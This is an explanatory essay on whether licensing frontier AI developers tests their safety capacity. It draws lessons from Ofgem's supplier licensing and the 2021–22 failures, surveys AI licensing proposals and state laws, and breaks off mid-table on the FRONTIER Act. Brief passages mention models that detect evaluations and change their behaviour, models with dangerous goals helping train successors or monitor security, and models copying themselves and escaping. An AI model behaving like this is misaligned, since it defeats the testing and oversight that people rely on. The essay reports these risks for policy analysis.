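# Competence-based licensing of AI developers and whether it screens for safety capacity

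## Licences that test the applicant and licences that test the product

Under competence-based licensing, a public authority admits a firm to an industry only after the firm has shown that it can do the work, usually by proving that it has the expertise and the money. Electricity suppliers, banks and nuclear plant operators all face some version of it. Since 2023 lawmakers, academics and AI companies have proposed licences for frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. No law yet appears to require these developers to pass a general test of competence. If a regulator applied such a test and confirmed that an applicant had excellent engineers and ample money, it would have good reason to think that the company could build a powerful model and stay solvent while doing so. Whether it could also expect the company to keep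 that model from causing serious harm would depend on what the licence tests, when the test takes place, and what safety requires of a developer.

### What a licence is

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licence as permission to do something that the law otherwise prohibits, and compares licensing with three other tools that AI proposals often bundle with it. Disclosure rules make a company publish information, as food makers do on nutrition labels. Registration makes a company file information with the government. Makers of medical devices, for example, must list their products with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. An audit checks whether a system meets a rule or standard. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit when employers use AI in hiring. Licensing combines a substantial government review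 with the power to keep an applicant out until the review is over.

| Tool | Does the public get the information? | Does government review or approve? | Must it come before market entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | No | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Licensing | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit | No | Yes | No |

The table follows the classification by Guha and colleagues, who call it approximate. A scheme's official name does not reliably show where it belongs. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, for example, but only after weighing the costs and benefits of each one, which amounts to licensing. A disclosure rule can also work like a licence if only a few firms can afford to comply. The useful question about any scheme is whether the authority can refuse an applicant, and on what grounds.

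Most licences also combine an entry test, which an applicant must pass before it receives the licence, with licence conditions, which are duties it must keep meeting afterwards. For a lawyer, the bar examination is part of the entry test and continuing education is a condition.

### Firm, practitioner or product

A licence can apply to a firm, an individual practitioner or a product. Banks are licensed as firms. The authority examines the bank, which may then offer many accounts and loans without a new licence for each. Lawyers are licensed as individuals, based on their education, an examination and a character check. Vaccines are licensed as products. Before a company may sell one in the United States, the FDA reviews the laboratory and clinical studies, information about the manufacturer and the draft label, and sometimes inspects the manufacturer.

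Product approval here means permission for one particular product, granted after that product has been assessed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the broader term "approval regulation" for a licensing system that clears a product for development, production and marketing, citing aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models. The categories mix in practice, as the vaccine example shows. A commercial reactor needs a construction permit and then an operating licence, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants both to a particular applicant for a particular plant. Proposals for AI are just as varied, and Guha and colleagues found versions that would license companies, practitioners or the AI systems themselves.

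Whether a licence tests the applicant or the product matters because the two tests produce different kinds of evidence. A product test shows how one product behaved when examined. A test of the firm is more indirect because it is evidence about everything the firm later makes and does, including products that do not exist yet.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why US law tends to regulate drugs one by one and banks as institutions. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little to make that batch more dangerous. A bank provides its service continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking, because safety often depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model alone. An attacker may find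 a new way around a model's safeguards months after release. An insider may corrupt a company's process for detecting bad behaviour in its models. A model with dangerous goals may help to train its successors or to monitor the company's own security.

This is a good argument for looking at the firm, but only part of an argument for competence-based licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with whom a law should cover. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and they leave open what the law should then require. A law could regulate AI companies as companies without requiring them to prove their competence before starting work.

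### How developers make a frontier model

A developer first buys or rents a computing cluster, a large group of specialised chips that work together on one task, or gets access to one through a partner such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has computing power equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of about $35 billion.

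The next step is training, which starts with a model made of random numbers that has no abilities. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers, called weights, to reduce the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for desirable outputs. They usually alternate this with evaluations, or tests, until the results meet their specifications. Some evaluations measure useful skills, some look for dangerous ones, and some, known as red-teaming, have testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

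The developer then combines the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let the model search the web or run programs. It can use the resulting system internally, offer it to customers, or both. Some developers sell access over the internet and keep the weights private, while others publish the weights for anyone to download and alter. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system and updates it, often by further training.

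Internal use deserves particular attention because it can begin long before the public hears of a model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites evidence that models in internal use can become dangerously capable before they go on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders know especially little about the systems companies use internally.

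A regulator could require a licence at any of these stages. In an example from *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Alternatively, the regulator could require a single licence before any development, with conditions that apply through all the later stages.

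A regulator that licenses a developer before training starts has no model to evaluate, so it has to assess the applicant's staff, money, security, plans and record. Waiting for a finished model would give the regulator better evidence, but some of the harm could already have happened. Smith gives the example of a rival state stealing a model from a poorly secured cluster as soon as it is trained. Product approval can also come too early, because the model may be updated and the approved version may not stay in use for long. There is therefore a reasonable case for testing the developer as well as the model, provided that the test of the developer measures something relevant to safety.

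### Compute thresholds

Before a regulator can test anyone, the law has to say which developers need to apply. The most common dividing line is the amount of computation, or "compute", that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, FLOP counts the total number of calculations in a training run, whereas FLOPS, with a capital S, measures how many a machine performs per second. The total is roughly:

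training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 30 days, the total is about 10²⁶ FLOP.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's frontier AI law also uses 10²⁶. Estimates collected in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its successor, GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Both are above the EU threshold but below California's. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

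These thresholds are simple to state but become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first notable model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025. If trends continue, it expects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. It can also miss capable models, because a model often performs better with more computing time per question, and that time does not count as training. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass would take perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen, which seems right as long as nobody treats them as a measure of danger.

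Laws can use other criteria, separately or together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) groups them into four types: properties of the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model, properties of the model (such as its score on a test of hacking skill), and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). ARI would cover only developers that have begun or completed a 10²⁶ FLOP training run and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

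A threshold of this kind determines who has to apply for a licence, but not who should get one. However, a company that has already trained a model at that scale has shown that it can raise a great deal of money and run a very difficult engineering project. If the entry test covers only general technical skill and sound finances, most established developers are likely to pass, and the regulator will learn little that it did not already know from the threshold.

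### Which harms regulators have in mind

Frontier regulation mostly targets severe harms rather than everyday errors or unfair decisions. The list in ARI's blueprint is fairly typical. It covers help in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, offensive cyber capability, and harmful manipulation, including large-scale influence campaigns by foreign states. It also covers the automation of AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than safeguards, and autonomy, which includes models that pursue aims their developers did not intend and that people may be unable to control.

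Preventing misuse requires a developer to know what its model could do for a malicious user, restrict that help, and stop thieves from copying the weights. To prevent loss of control, the developer has to find out how the model itself behaves, including when only the company's own staff use it.

### The three parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity means the people, methods, money, authority and habits that let a developer find serious risks and act on them. Its three parts are knowing how to find risks, having the means to reduce them, and being willing and organised to act. The usual competence test covers these parts unevenly. Good engineers help find risks and design safeguards, and money pays for both, but neither is evidence of who in the company can stop a release or whether that person would do so.

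Finding risks is a specialised skill. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, lists threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting among the main practices. Threat modelling means working out in advance who or what could cause harm, and how. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, so even well-run tests can mislead. A developer therefore needs people who can recognise when a reassuring result may be unreliable.

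Once a developer has found a risk, it needs some way to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) describes defence in depth, a strategy in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one failure does less damage. Each layer takes staff, computing power and time, and a company short of money may skimp on all of them. But even a rich developer cannot buy a reliable safeguard that nobody has invented, and can then reduce the risk only by holding the model back.

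Holding a model back depends on will and organisation. Somebody needs the authority to delay a profitable release, the warning has to reach that person in time, and the company has to accept the cost. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asserts that, within the past two years, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. ARI campaigns for binding federal standards, and a company may sometimes have a sound reason to revise a commitment. Still, these developers are among the best staffed and best funded in the world, so a lack of engineers or money probably doesn't explain their retreat. A regulator that looked only at staff and accounts could license a company that lacks the will or organisation to hold a model back. This would be a false pass, a licence granted to an applicant without adequate safety capacity.

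## How utility licences test expertise and finances

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, tests the expertise and finances of companies that apply to sell gas or electricity, and it publishes its criteria and scoring method. Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 licensed suppliers failed, and official reviewers then examined how far the licensing rules were to blame.

An energy supplier buys gas and electricity on the wholesale market and sells them to homes and businesses. It doesn't need to own a power station, a pipeline or a cable, so it is most likely to cause harm by running out of money, sending out wrong bills or treating customers unfairly. Anyone who supplies energy without a licence or an exemption commits an offence.

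### One application from start to finish

On 18 July 2025 Tesla Energy Ventures, a British subsidiary of the American carmaker, gave public notice that it had applied to supply electricity. Ofgem took comments until 22 August and continued its assessment until the following March, and the licence took effect on 11 March 2026. According to Ofgem's *Tesla Energy Ventures Ltd approved to supply electricity in Great Britain* (2026), officials examined the company's operations, finances, governance and ability to meet its continuing duties, as they do for every supply applicant. Ofgem's draft guidance, *Apply for a gas or electricity licence* (2025), sets out what an applicant must file. Ofgem adopted the draft two months later with a few small corrections, listed in *Updating the licence application guidance* (2025).

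The applicant sends a form and a fee. Ofgem aims to check within 15 working days that the application is complete and has no material inaccuracies. The decision period begins only after this check. It was nine months when Tesla applied and is now six. Ofgem can extend the period once, and can pause it and restart it from the beginning if information is missing. For some other energy licences, such as those for generators, an applicant can receive the licence automatically if Ofgem misses the deadline. Ofgem ended automatic approval for suppliers in late 2021 to give itself time to examine their business models.

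Officials then score the application for risk under five headings. Each gets zero for low risk, one for medium or two for high.

| Heading | What earns a low-risk score | What earns a high-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Company details | Details match public records, with no history of insolvency | Clear inconsistencies, past insolvency and no VAT registration |
| Plans to start trading | Clear steps and realistic dates | Too little detail, or large gaps in management |
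| Licensing history | No refused or revoked licences | Refusals or revocations that bear on the new application |
| Suitability | Clean records and openness with Ofgem | Clear adverse evidence, or false or misleading information |
| Evidence specific to supply | Adequate resources, tested forecasts and proof of funding | Insufficient or implausible information, and no signed certificate of adequacy |

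If the total exceeds two, Ofgem may ask for certified documents, CVs covering at least the last ten years, and proof that the applicant has contacted the bodies that run the industry's technical and commercial codes. It can also interview the directors. Supply applicants commonly face this second round of checks, although Ofgem can refuse an application without holding one.

The applicant describes its plans for its first two years of trading. It names the key people already in place, forecasts how many staff each function will need, and explains how it will supervise contractors. It also describes its computer systems for customer switching, billing and records. Ofgem wants to know how its staff and systems will cope with growth, because new suppliers have got into serious trouble by expanding beyond their abilities.

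Ofgem considers whether an applicant's managers have the necessary abilities or access to people who do. It does not require experience in the energy industry, and it gives more weight to experience of handling a retail supplier's financial risks than to experience of energy supply in general. Ofgem often assesses applicants before they are fully set up, when some senior posts may still be empty and some contracts may depend on the licence.

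The applicant files two years of financial forecasts, including monthly cash flow, and proves it has funding for at least the first year. If the funding comes from outside, the applicant must show the terms and prove it can legally access the money. It also runs stress tests to estimate how the business would fare in conditions such as volatile prices, an extreme winter, or growth much faster or slower than planned.

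Much of the financial questioning concerns hedging, which means agreeing now on the price of energy that the supplier will need later. If a supplier promises customers a fixed price for a year but buys their energy day by day, it loses money on every unit it sells when the wholesale price rises above what customers pay.

A supplier can run its business on customers' credit balances, which are payments for energy they have not yet used. Ofgem expects an applicant to show that it can carry its risks without relying on this money. A company that plans to supply households must also show how it will meet a capital target, which rises with its number of household customers, and hold cash worth at least 20% of those customers' credit balances. The board then signs a certificate stating that it reasonably expects the company to have adequate resources for its first year.

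The applicant writes a statement of how it will treat customers fairly, identify those who are vulnerable, handle complaints and bill accurately. It must plan a ratio of customer service staff to customers and explain how it will train the staff. If it intends to supply households, its forecasts must also fit the price cap, a legal limit on what suppliers can charge on some tariffs.

Ofgem asks whether the applicant is "fit and proper". It checks directors, major shareholders, anyone in effective control and any manager with significant influence, including the heads of finance, risk, technology and trading. They must disclose criminal convictions, insolvencies, disqualifications, action by any regulator in any country, and links to a supplier that failed, including links that ended within the year before the failure. None of these facts leads to automatic refusal under this part of the test.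 Ofgem weighs how recent and serious the events were and the individual's role in them, but it is likely to refuse an applicant that hides a link to a failed supplier.

### What counts as failing, and what a pass allows

Ofgem will refuse an application if a person with significant influence is bankrupt or disqualified from running companies, if the information is false or misleading, or if the evidence is insufficient to satisfy the criteria. It may refuse if the company has not shown that it can comply with its licence. Before refusing, it sends the applicant its reasons and usually allows ten working days for a reply. The applicant can reapply, but only with changes that address those reasons.

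A successful applicant may supply homes and businesses, or businesses alone if it asked for the narrower licence. If it does not start supplying within 12 months, Ofgem can revoke the licence. From the first day it must comply with many licence conditions. Three of them closely follow the entry test and require it to keep the staff and systems to run the business, keep enough capital and cash, and make sure that its senior managers remain fit and proper.

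The company must then keep reporting to Ofgem, which collects financial figures every month, stress test results every three or six months, and a self-assessment of financial adequacy every year. Ofgem can also reassess a supplier that is approaching 50,000 household customers for either fuel, and again at 200,000.

Under its *Supply licence application improvements* (2026), Ofgem can also tailor a licence to an unusual business by limiting it to a certain period, area, type of customer or number of customers, or by adding extra monitoring. A cap on customer numbers restricts the damage such a business can do while Ofgem learns how it behaves.

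Ofgem calls its licensing process "a point in time assessment" and does not approve the applicant's business plan. It warns outsiders not to treat a licence as assurance about the company's prospects or conduct, and it does not try to prevent every failure.

### Where physical safety fits in

The supplier test protects continuity of supply, customers' money and fair dealing. It covers physical safety only in minor ways, for instance when a supplier explains how it will meet the safety rules for installing meters.

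The division is clearer for companies that run the pipes and wires. An applicant for a gas transporter or electricity distribution licence does not have to send Ofgem any information about the safe operation of its system. Ofgem instead consults the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and takes account of its opinion. For certain private gas networks, such as one that serves a university, Ofgem asks whether the HSE has approved a safety case or is discussing one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated circumstances.

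A train company in the EU needs two separate permissions to use the tracks. The first is an operating licence under Directive 2012/34/EU, for which it must show good repute, financial fitness, professional competence and cover for its legal liabilities. To be financially fit, it must be able to meet its obligations for 12 months on realistic assumptions. The second is a safety certificate under Directive (EU) 2016/798, for which it must show that it has a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk, and that it can operate safely where it intends to run trains. The licence also covers some safety capacity, because professional competence includes having managers who can supervise operations safely, but authorities closely examine how the company controls risk when they assess it for the certificate.

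A new American airline must pass a similar pair of tests. The US Department of Transportation decides whether it is "fit, willing, and able", based on its managers' skill, its finances and its record of complying with the law. The airline usually needs enough money to cover start-up costs and three months of normal operations without any revenue. The Federal Aviation Administration, an agency within the department, decides whether the airline has the right equipment and can operate safely. Its inspectors study the airline's manuals, training and maintenance before issuing an operating certificate. The airline cannot carry paying passengers until it has passed both tests.

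Some licensing laws test capacity and safety together. The original version of New South Wales's Water Industry Competition Act 2006 required a private water company to show that it had, and would continue to have, the technical, financial and organisational capacity for the work, and that it could do the work without a significant risk to public health. Lawmakers can therefore include safety in a competence test, as they also do in nuclear site licensing, but they have to write it into the law. An AI law modelled on Ofgem's supplier test, or on the economic half of the railway and airline systems, would leave out the safety checks that other regulators carry out.

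### The proposed load control licence

Britain is considering a licence for load control that would cover one kind of safety. Load control means adjusting a customer's electricity use remotely, for example by delaying the charging of an electric car until power is cheap. In December 2025 the government published draft rules for companies that do this with household devices such as car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero explained in *SSES* (2025) that a company would need a licence if it creates, changes or times the signals that control the devices, or if it contracts with customers to provide the service.

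Much of the proposal consists of familiar consumer protection rules on fair treatment, complaints and clear information. Energy UK (2026), the industry's trade association, found the consumer duties in the proposed application form so similar to those for existing licences that it questioned why licensed suppliers should have to provide the information again.

Cyber security is the new element. Someone who broke into a load control company's systems might be able to switch very many devices at once and disturb the electricity grid, harming people who were never its customers. Proof of funding and a good complaints department do not protect against that. The department therefore proposed two levels of cyber security standard. A company that controls less than 300 megawatts would have to meet the lower one as a condition of its licence. Companies at or above 300 megawatts, which could do the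 most damage, would have to meet the higher one under separate legislation on the security of networks and information systems.

### The supplier failures of 2021–22

When Ofgem first licensed new competitors in the early 2000s, it asked for business plans and financial statements. It later stopped asking about business models, working capital and financial viability. The UK National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022) reports that Ofgem itself called this a "low bar" approach. Ofgem had not formally refused a supply licence since 2002, although some applicants withdrew after it warned them that it was inclined to refuse. The checks on individuals required applicants to disclose only unspent criminal convictions and director disqualifications, according to Utility Week's *Ofgem shakes-up new entry criteria, but will it be enough?*.

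Ofgem set a low bar for licences because it wanted new suppliers to force prices down. Six large companies had long dominated the market, and the UK's competition authority estimated that weak competition had cost customers about £1.4 billion a year between 2012 and 2015. The number of household suppliers rose from 12 in December 2010 to a peak of 70 in mid-2018.

After several energy suppliers failed, Ofgem tightened its entry test in July 2019, introducing the criteria it still uses on resources, understanding of obligations and fitness. As Mason reported in *New energy suppliers to face tougher checks* (2019), applicants now had to show that they could fund their first year. But the seven household suppliers that entered the market between July 2019 and the National Audit Office's report in June 2022 all used licences granted under the old rules. The failures are therefore evidence about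 the earlier, weaker test, and neither support nor discredit the 2019 test, which no new household supplier had yet faced.

Wholesale gas prices rose nearly sixfold between February and December 2021. From July 2021, 29 suppliers serving nearly four million households failed. None of these households lost its supply. Ofgem moved about 2.4 million customers to other companies through its "supplier of last resort" process, and an administrator ran Bulb Energy, the largest company to fail, with public money.

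In June 2022 the National Audit Office reported that energy supplier failures, excluding Bulb's, would cost an estimated £2.7 billion, or about £94 for each customer, which all energy customers would pay through their bills. This included £1.8 billion that Ofgem had already approved for companies that took on the failed suppliers' customers, about £548 million in further claims, and £296 million that failed suppliers had not paid towards renewable energy schemes. The government had also spent £0.9 billion on running Bulb in 2021–22 and budgeted another £1.0 billion for the following year, some of which it might recover by selling the company.

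Better licensing would not have saved the whole £1.8 billion. Oxera's *Review of Ofgem's regulation of the energy supply market* (2022), which Ofgem commissioned from the economics consultancy, attributes about £1.7 billion of the approved sum to the gap between the wholesale price of energy and the price that the cap allowed companies to charge their new customers. Part of this was a transfer between groups of customers, since someone had to pay for the energy. The costs that Oxera could clearly identify as avoidable were far smaller: £66 million in lost credit balances, £48 million in financing costs and £6 million for moving customers. Oxera added that different regulation would probably have prevented some of the failures behind the £1.7 billion too, but did not estimate the saving.

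### Why so many suppliers failed together

According to Oxera, the rules had offered new suppliers a "free bet". An owner could enter the market with very little money and use customers' advance payments to run the business. If wholesale prices stayed low, the company could undercut its rivals, grow and make a profit. If prices jumped, the owner could walk away and leave other people to pay for the collapse.

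Oxera described two risky business models. Under the growth model, a supplier paid today's costs with money from new customers, which worked only while it kept growing. Under the timing model, a supplier entered the market when wholesale prices were low, offered long contracts at those prices and saved money by hedging too little. Ofgem's poor records make it impossible to tell how many suppliers followed each model, but the accounts of those that failed fit the description. Every failed supplier in Oxera's sample had negative equity, meaning it owed more than it owned. The National Audit Office checked administrators' reports on 24 of the 29 failed suppliers, and 17 of the reports mentioned insufficient hedging.

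The National Audit Office concluded that Ofgem's approach to licensing and monitoring had increased the risk and cost of failure, though Ofgem could not have stopped the rise in wholesale prices from hurting customers. Oxera found that Ofgem had pursued competition without properly weighing it against financial resilience. Jonathan Brearley, Ofgem's chief executive, largely agreed. He apologised to a parliamentary committee and said that earlier financial controls would probably have meant fewer failures, Argus Media reported in *Regulation could have reduced market failure*.

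Customers of the new suppliers had paid less for energy for years, and Oxera accepted that stricter rules would have kept some competitors out and probably raised prices. The National Audit Office thought that these savings had probably offset some of the cost of the failures, though it could not say how much. But customers who had rarely switched supplier gained little from the price war and still had to help pay for the failures.

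### What an entry test could have caught

A stricter entry test would probably have stopped some of the weakest companies. Before granting a licence, Ofgem could have required owners to invest substantial money of their own, so that they had more to lose if the company failed. It could also have rejected plans that depended on spending customers' credit balances, and asked how the company would survive a sharp rise in wholesale prices. Ofgem now checks all three, which requires only documents and arithmetic.

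Even a good stress test depends on choosing the right shock. Wholesale prices were fairly stable from 2010 to the end of 2020, and the National Audit Office found that Ofgem had failed to imagine a long period of volatile prices. If Ofgem had used its current application form in 2018, with the assumptions it held then, it might have tested suppliers against a mild shock and passed many of them.

Other weaknesses appeared only after entry. A supplier could start with enough capital for its first customers and then sign up many more without raising its capital. It could hedge carefully at first and stop when hedging seemed a waste of money. Owners could take money out, or move valuable hedging contracts to a parent company shortly before the supplier collapsed. To stop any of this, a regulator has to keep checking the accounts and have the power to intervene.

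The danger to the market as a whole was even harder to see from individual applications, because an official could have judged the cost of each company's failure acceptable and still missed the combined cost. If one small supplier bets on low prices and fails, another company can easily take over its customers. When many suppliers make the same bet, a single price rise can bring them down together, just when their customers are most expensive to take on. Oxera found that Ofgem had not fully analysed this risk, even as lightly funded companies gained market share.

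Supervision lagged well behind the entry test. Ofgem began considering tighter rules for existing suppliers in 2018 but introduced none until January 2021. It then required suppliers to responsibly manage any costs that could fall on others if they failed, created the checks at customer milestones, and gave itself the power to demand an independent audit. But the National Audit Office concluded that shareholders still had nothing to lose by leaving the market, because Ofgem had not required them to commit enough of their own money.

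The crisis led to much stronger rules. In March 2022 Ofgem told applicants that they would need resilient business models and the capacity to manage significant financial risks without inappropriately passing them on to customers (Ofgem, 2022). It later added the capital target and the 20% cash test, which apply to household suppliers at entry and for as long as they operate.

As one of its emergency measures, Ofgem extended the time for assessing a supply application in late 2021 from 75 working days to six months, and then to nine. In February 2026 it cut the time back to six months, saying that the market had stabilised and that its continuing financial rules had reduced the risk from new entrants. It declined to cut the time further because its assessments were now more detailed than before the crisis.

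## What AI licensing proposals and laws ask of developers

Under most licensing proposals for frontier developers since 2023, the regulator would assess a model, a written plan or a set of safety procedures. Very few proposals would have it examine an applicant's staff and finances as closely as Ofgem examines an electricity supplier's. The American states that have passed frontier AI laws don't grant licences. They require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and Illinois will also require the larger ones to hire an outside auditor.

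### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the country needed an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also suggested testing models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping, and having independent experts audit them. These tests assess the model, and Altman's outline did not include a check on whether the applicant had qualified staff or enough money.

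Later that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea further and described two licences. To get a deployment licence, a developer would show that its model met a set of safety standards. At a minimum, it would have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it, let outside experts examine it, decide how to release it based on the risk, and respond to new information after release.

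A development licence would come before training. The applicant might have to prove that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of risks and incidents, and assessed the risks of each training run in advance. These requirements would test the developer's security and organisation, which matter for safety, but not its staff's qualifications or its solvency. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise smaller companies that struggle with the cost of complying, whereas Ofgem would treat a shortage of money as a reason to refuse an applicant.

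In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a US AI law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a later proposal for a federal AI regulator, quotes the framework's conditions for a licence. A developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the regulator could audit companies that applied. An audit could show whether a company actually ran the programmes described in its documents. But the conditions set no standard for the programmes' funding or the people who run them.

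Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham had introduced a different kind of licence that July, for the largest online platforms. Whether a platform needed one depended on its number of users and on its owner's sales or market value. A new commission could revoke the licence after repeated and serious misconduct. The licence would have given the government power over companies that were already very large, but it was not designed to test newcomers' competence. Congress passed neither plan.

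### Permission to train a model

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a paper from ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes a US licence for training any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant would file a detailed plan for managing the risks of developing and using the model, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. In ControlAI's British version, the plan must match the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Neither version mentions a test of staff or finances. A good plan is some evidence of expertise, but a company can hire consultants to write one and may lack the people to carry it out.

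ControlAI would add a licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second, a level that a few hundred advanced chips can reach, and another for applications built on licensed models. It would also ban any system, even one below the licensing threshold, if the developer could not make a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities. This requirement tests the product, and would probably be much harder to meet than the requirement for the plan.

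The scheme in *Certified Safe* borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs. A developer that wants to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must first submit an application with five parts:

- a full description of the model, its training data and where the developer will deploy it
- a timetable for training, with the amount of computation at each stage
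- predictions of how capable the model will be at several points during training
- the safety measures the developer will use during training and early testing
- evidence that the data centres and other places that hold the model are secure enough for it

A board of independent experts and officials checks the application and can refuse it. During training, the developer and the regulator agree on what requirements the finished model must meet and which experiments would prove that it meets them. The developer then runs the experiments and can release the model only if the regulator accepts the results.

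The board considers the applicant's maturity and experience only when deciding how closely to supervise the project. The predictions test expertise more directly. An applicant must justify them with data and argument, and the regulator is unlikely to approve an application whose reasoning it cannot verify. If the model's performance later falls outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its forecasts. A company that doesn't understand its own training methods would find this difficult. Still, a developer could accurately predict that its model will be good at hacking without knowing how to stop it from helping criminals.

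The scheme has no financial test. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that testing the model instead of the developer is difficult, because nobody yet has a complete list of what makes a frontier model safe, or reliable experiments for every item on it. A dishonest applicant might also falsify its results or use the model internally without permission, so even a product test depends to some extent on the character of the company that supplies the data.

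### Licensing engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, has proposed licensing people instead. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the central passage of Sharma's article. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would develop technical standards for each field and discipline its own members, as the medical and legal professions do.

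This proposal puts more weight on expertise than any other proposal for AI. It also addresses willingness to act on a risk, because it would move control over design from companies to engineers with a duty to the public. Engineers who might lose the right to practise would have a strong reason to refuse dangerous work, and their employer could not give the task to someone without a licence.

However, a professional examination needs an agreed body of knowledge. One of Schneier's readers objected that the field was moving so fast that the profession would end up teaching and testing skills the industry no longer used. Schneier found the idea of licensing appealing but doubted that it was feasible. Licensing individuals would also reveal little about whether their employer had set aside enough computing power for safety tests, or whether its executives would accept a delay. A rule limited to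 commercial products might not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### A charter for AI companies

On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, the newest proposal for licensing whole companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. A new authority would decide on charters for companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve charters for larger ones.

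A chartered company would need a technical safety specialist on its board and an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Its executives would certify its safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would need product approval, separate from the company's licence, after tests in isolated government facilities.

Giving a safety officer direct access to the board is a sensible way to get warnings to people who can act on them, although the board may still ignore them. The framework is modeled on national banks, but the terms that Broadband Breakfast reports do not include the minimum capital or the review of managers' experience that a new bank faces. The framework also does not define an "AI company". A vote in Congress on each large developer would be an odd way to assess technical competence. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework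 into a bill.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of these models must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on disclosure and incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state assesses developers before they start work.

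Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, creates a registration system that looks more like licensing, but the state does not judge whether a company is fit to operate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. From January 2027, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its fees. According to the National Law Review, the statement covers the company's identity, its offices in Illinois, some information about its owners, and contact details.

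The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The more serious duties begin in 2028, when these companies must publish a risk framework, follow it, and pay for an annual independent audit. If a company breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

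### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It divides them into three tiers, and companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers.

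| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
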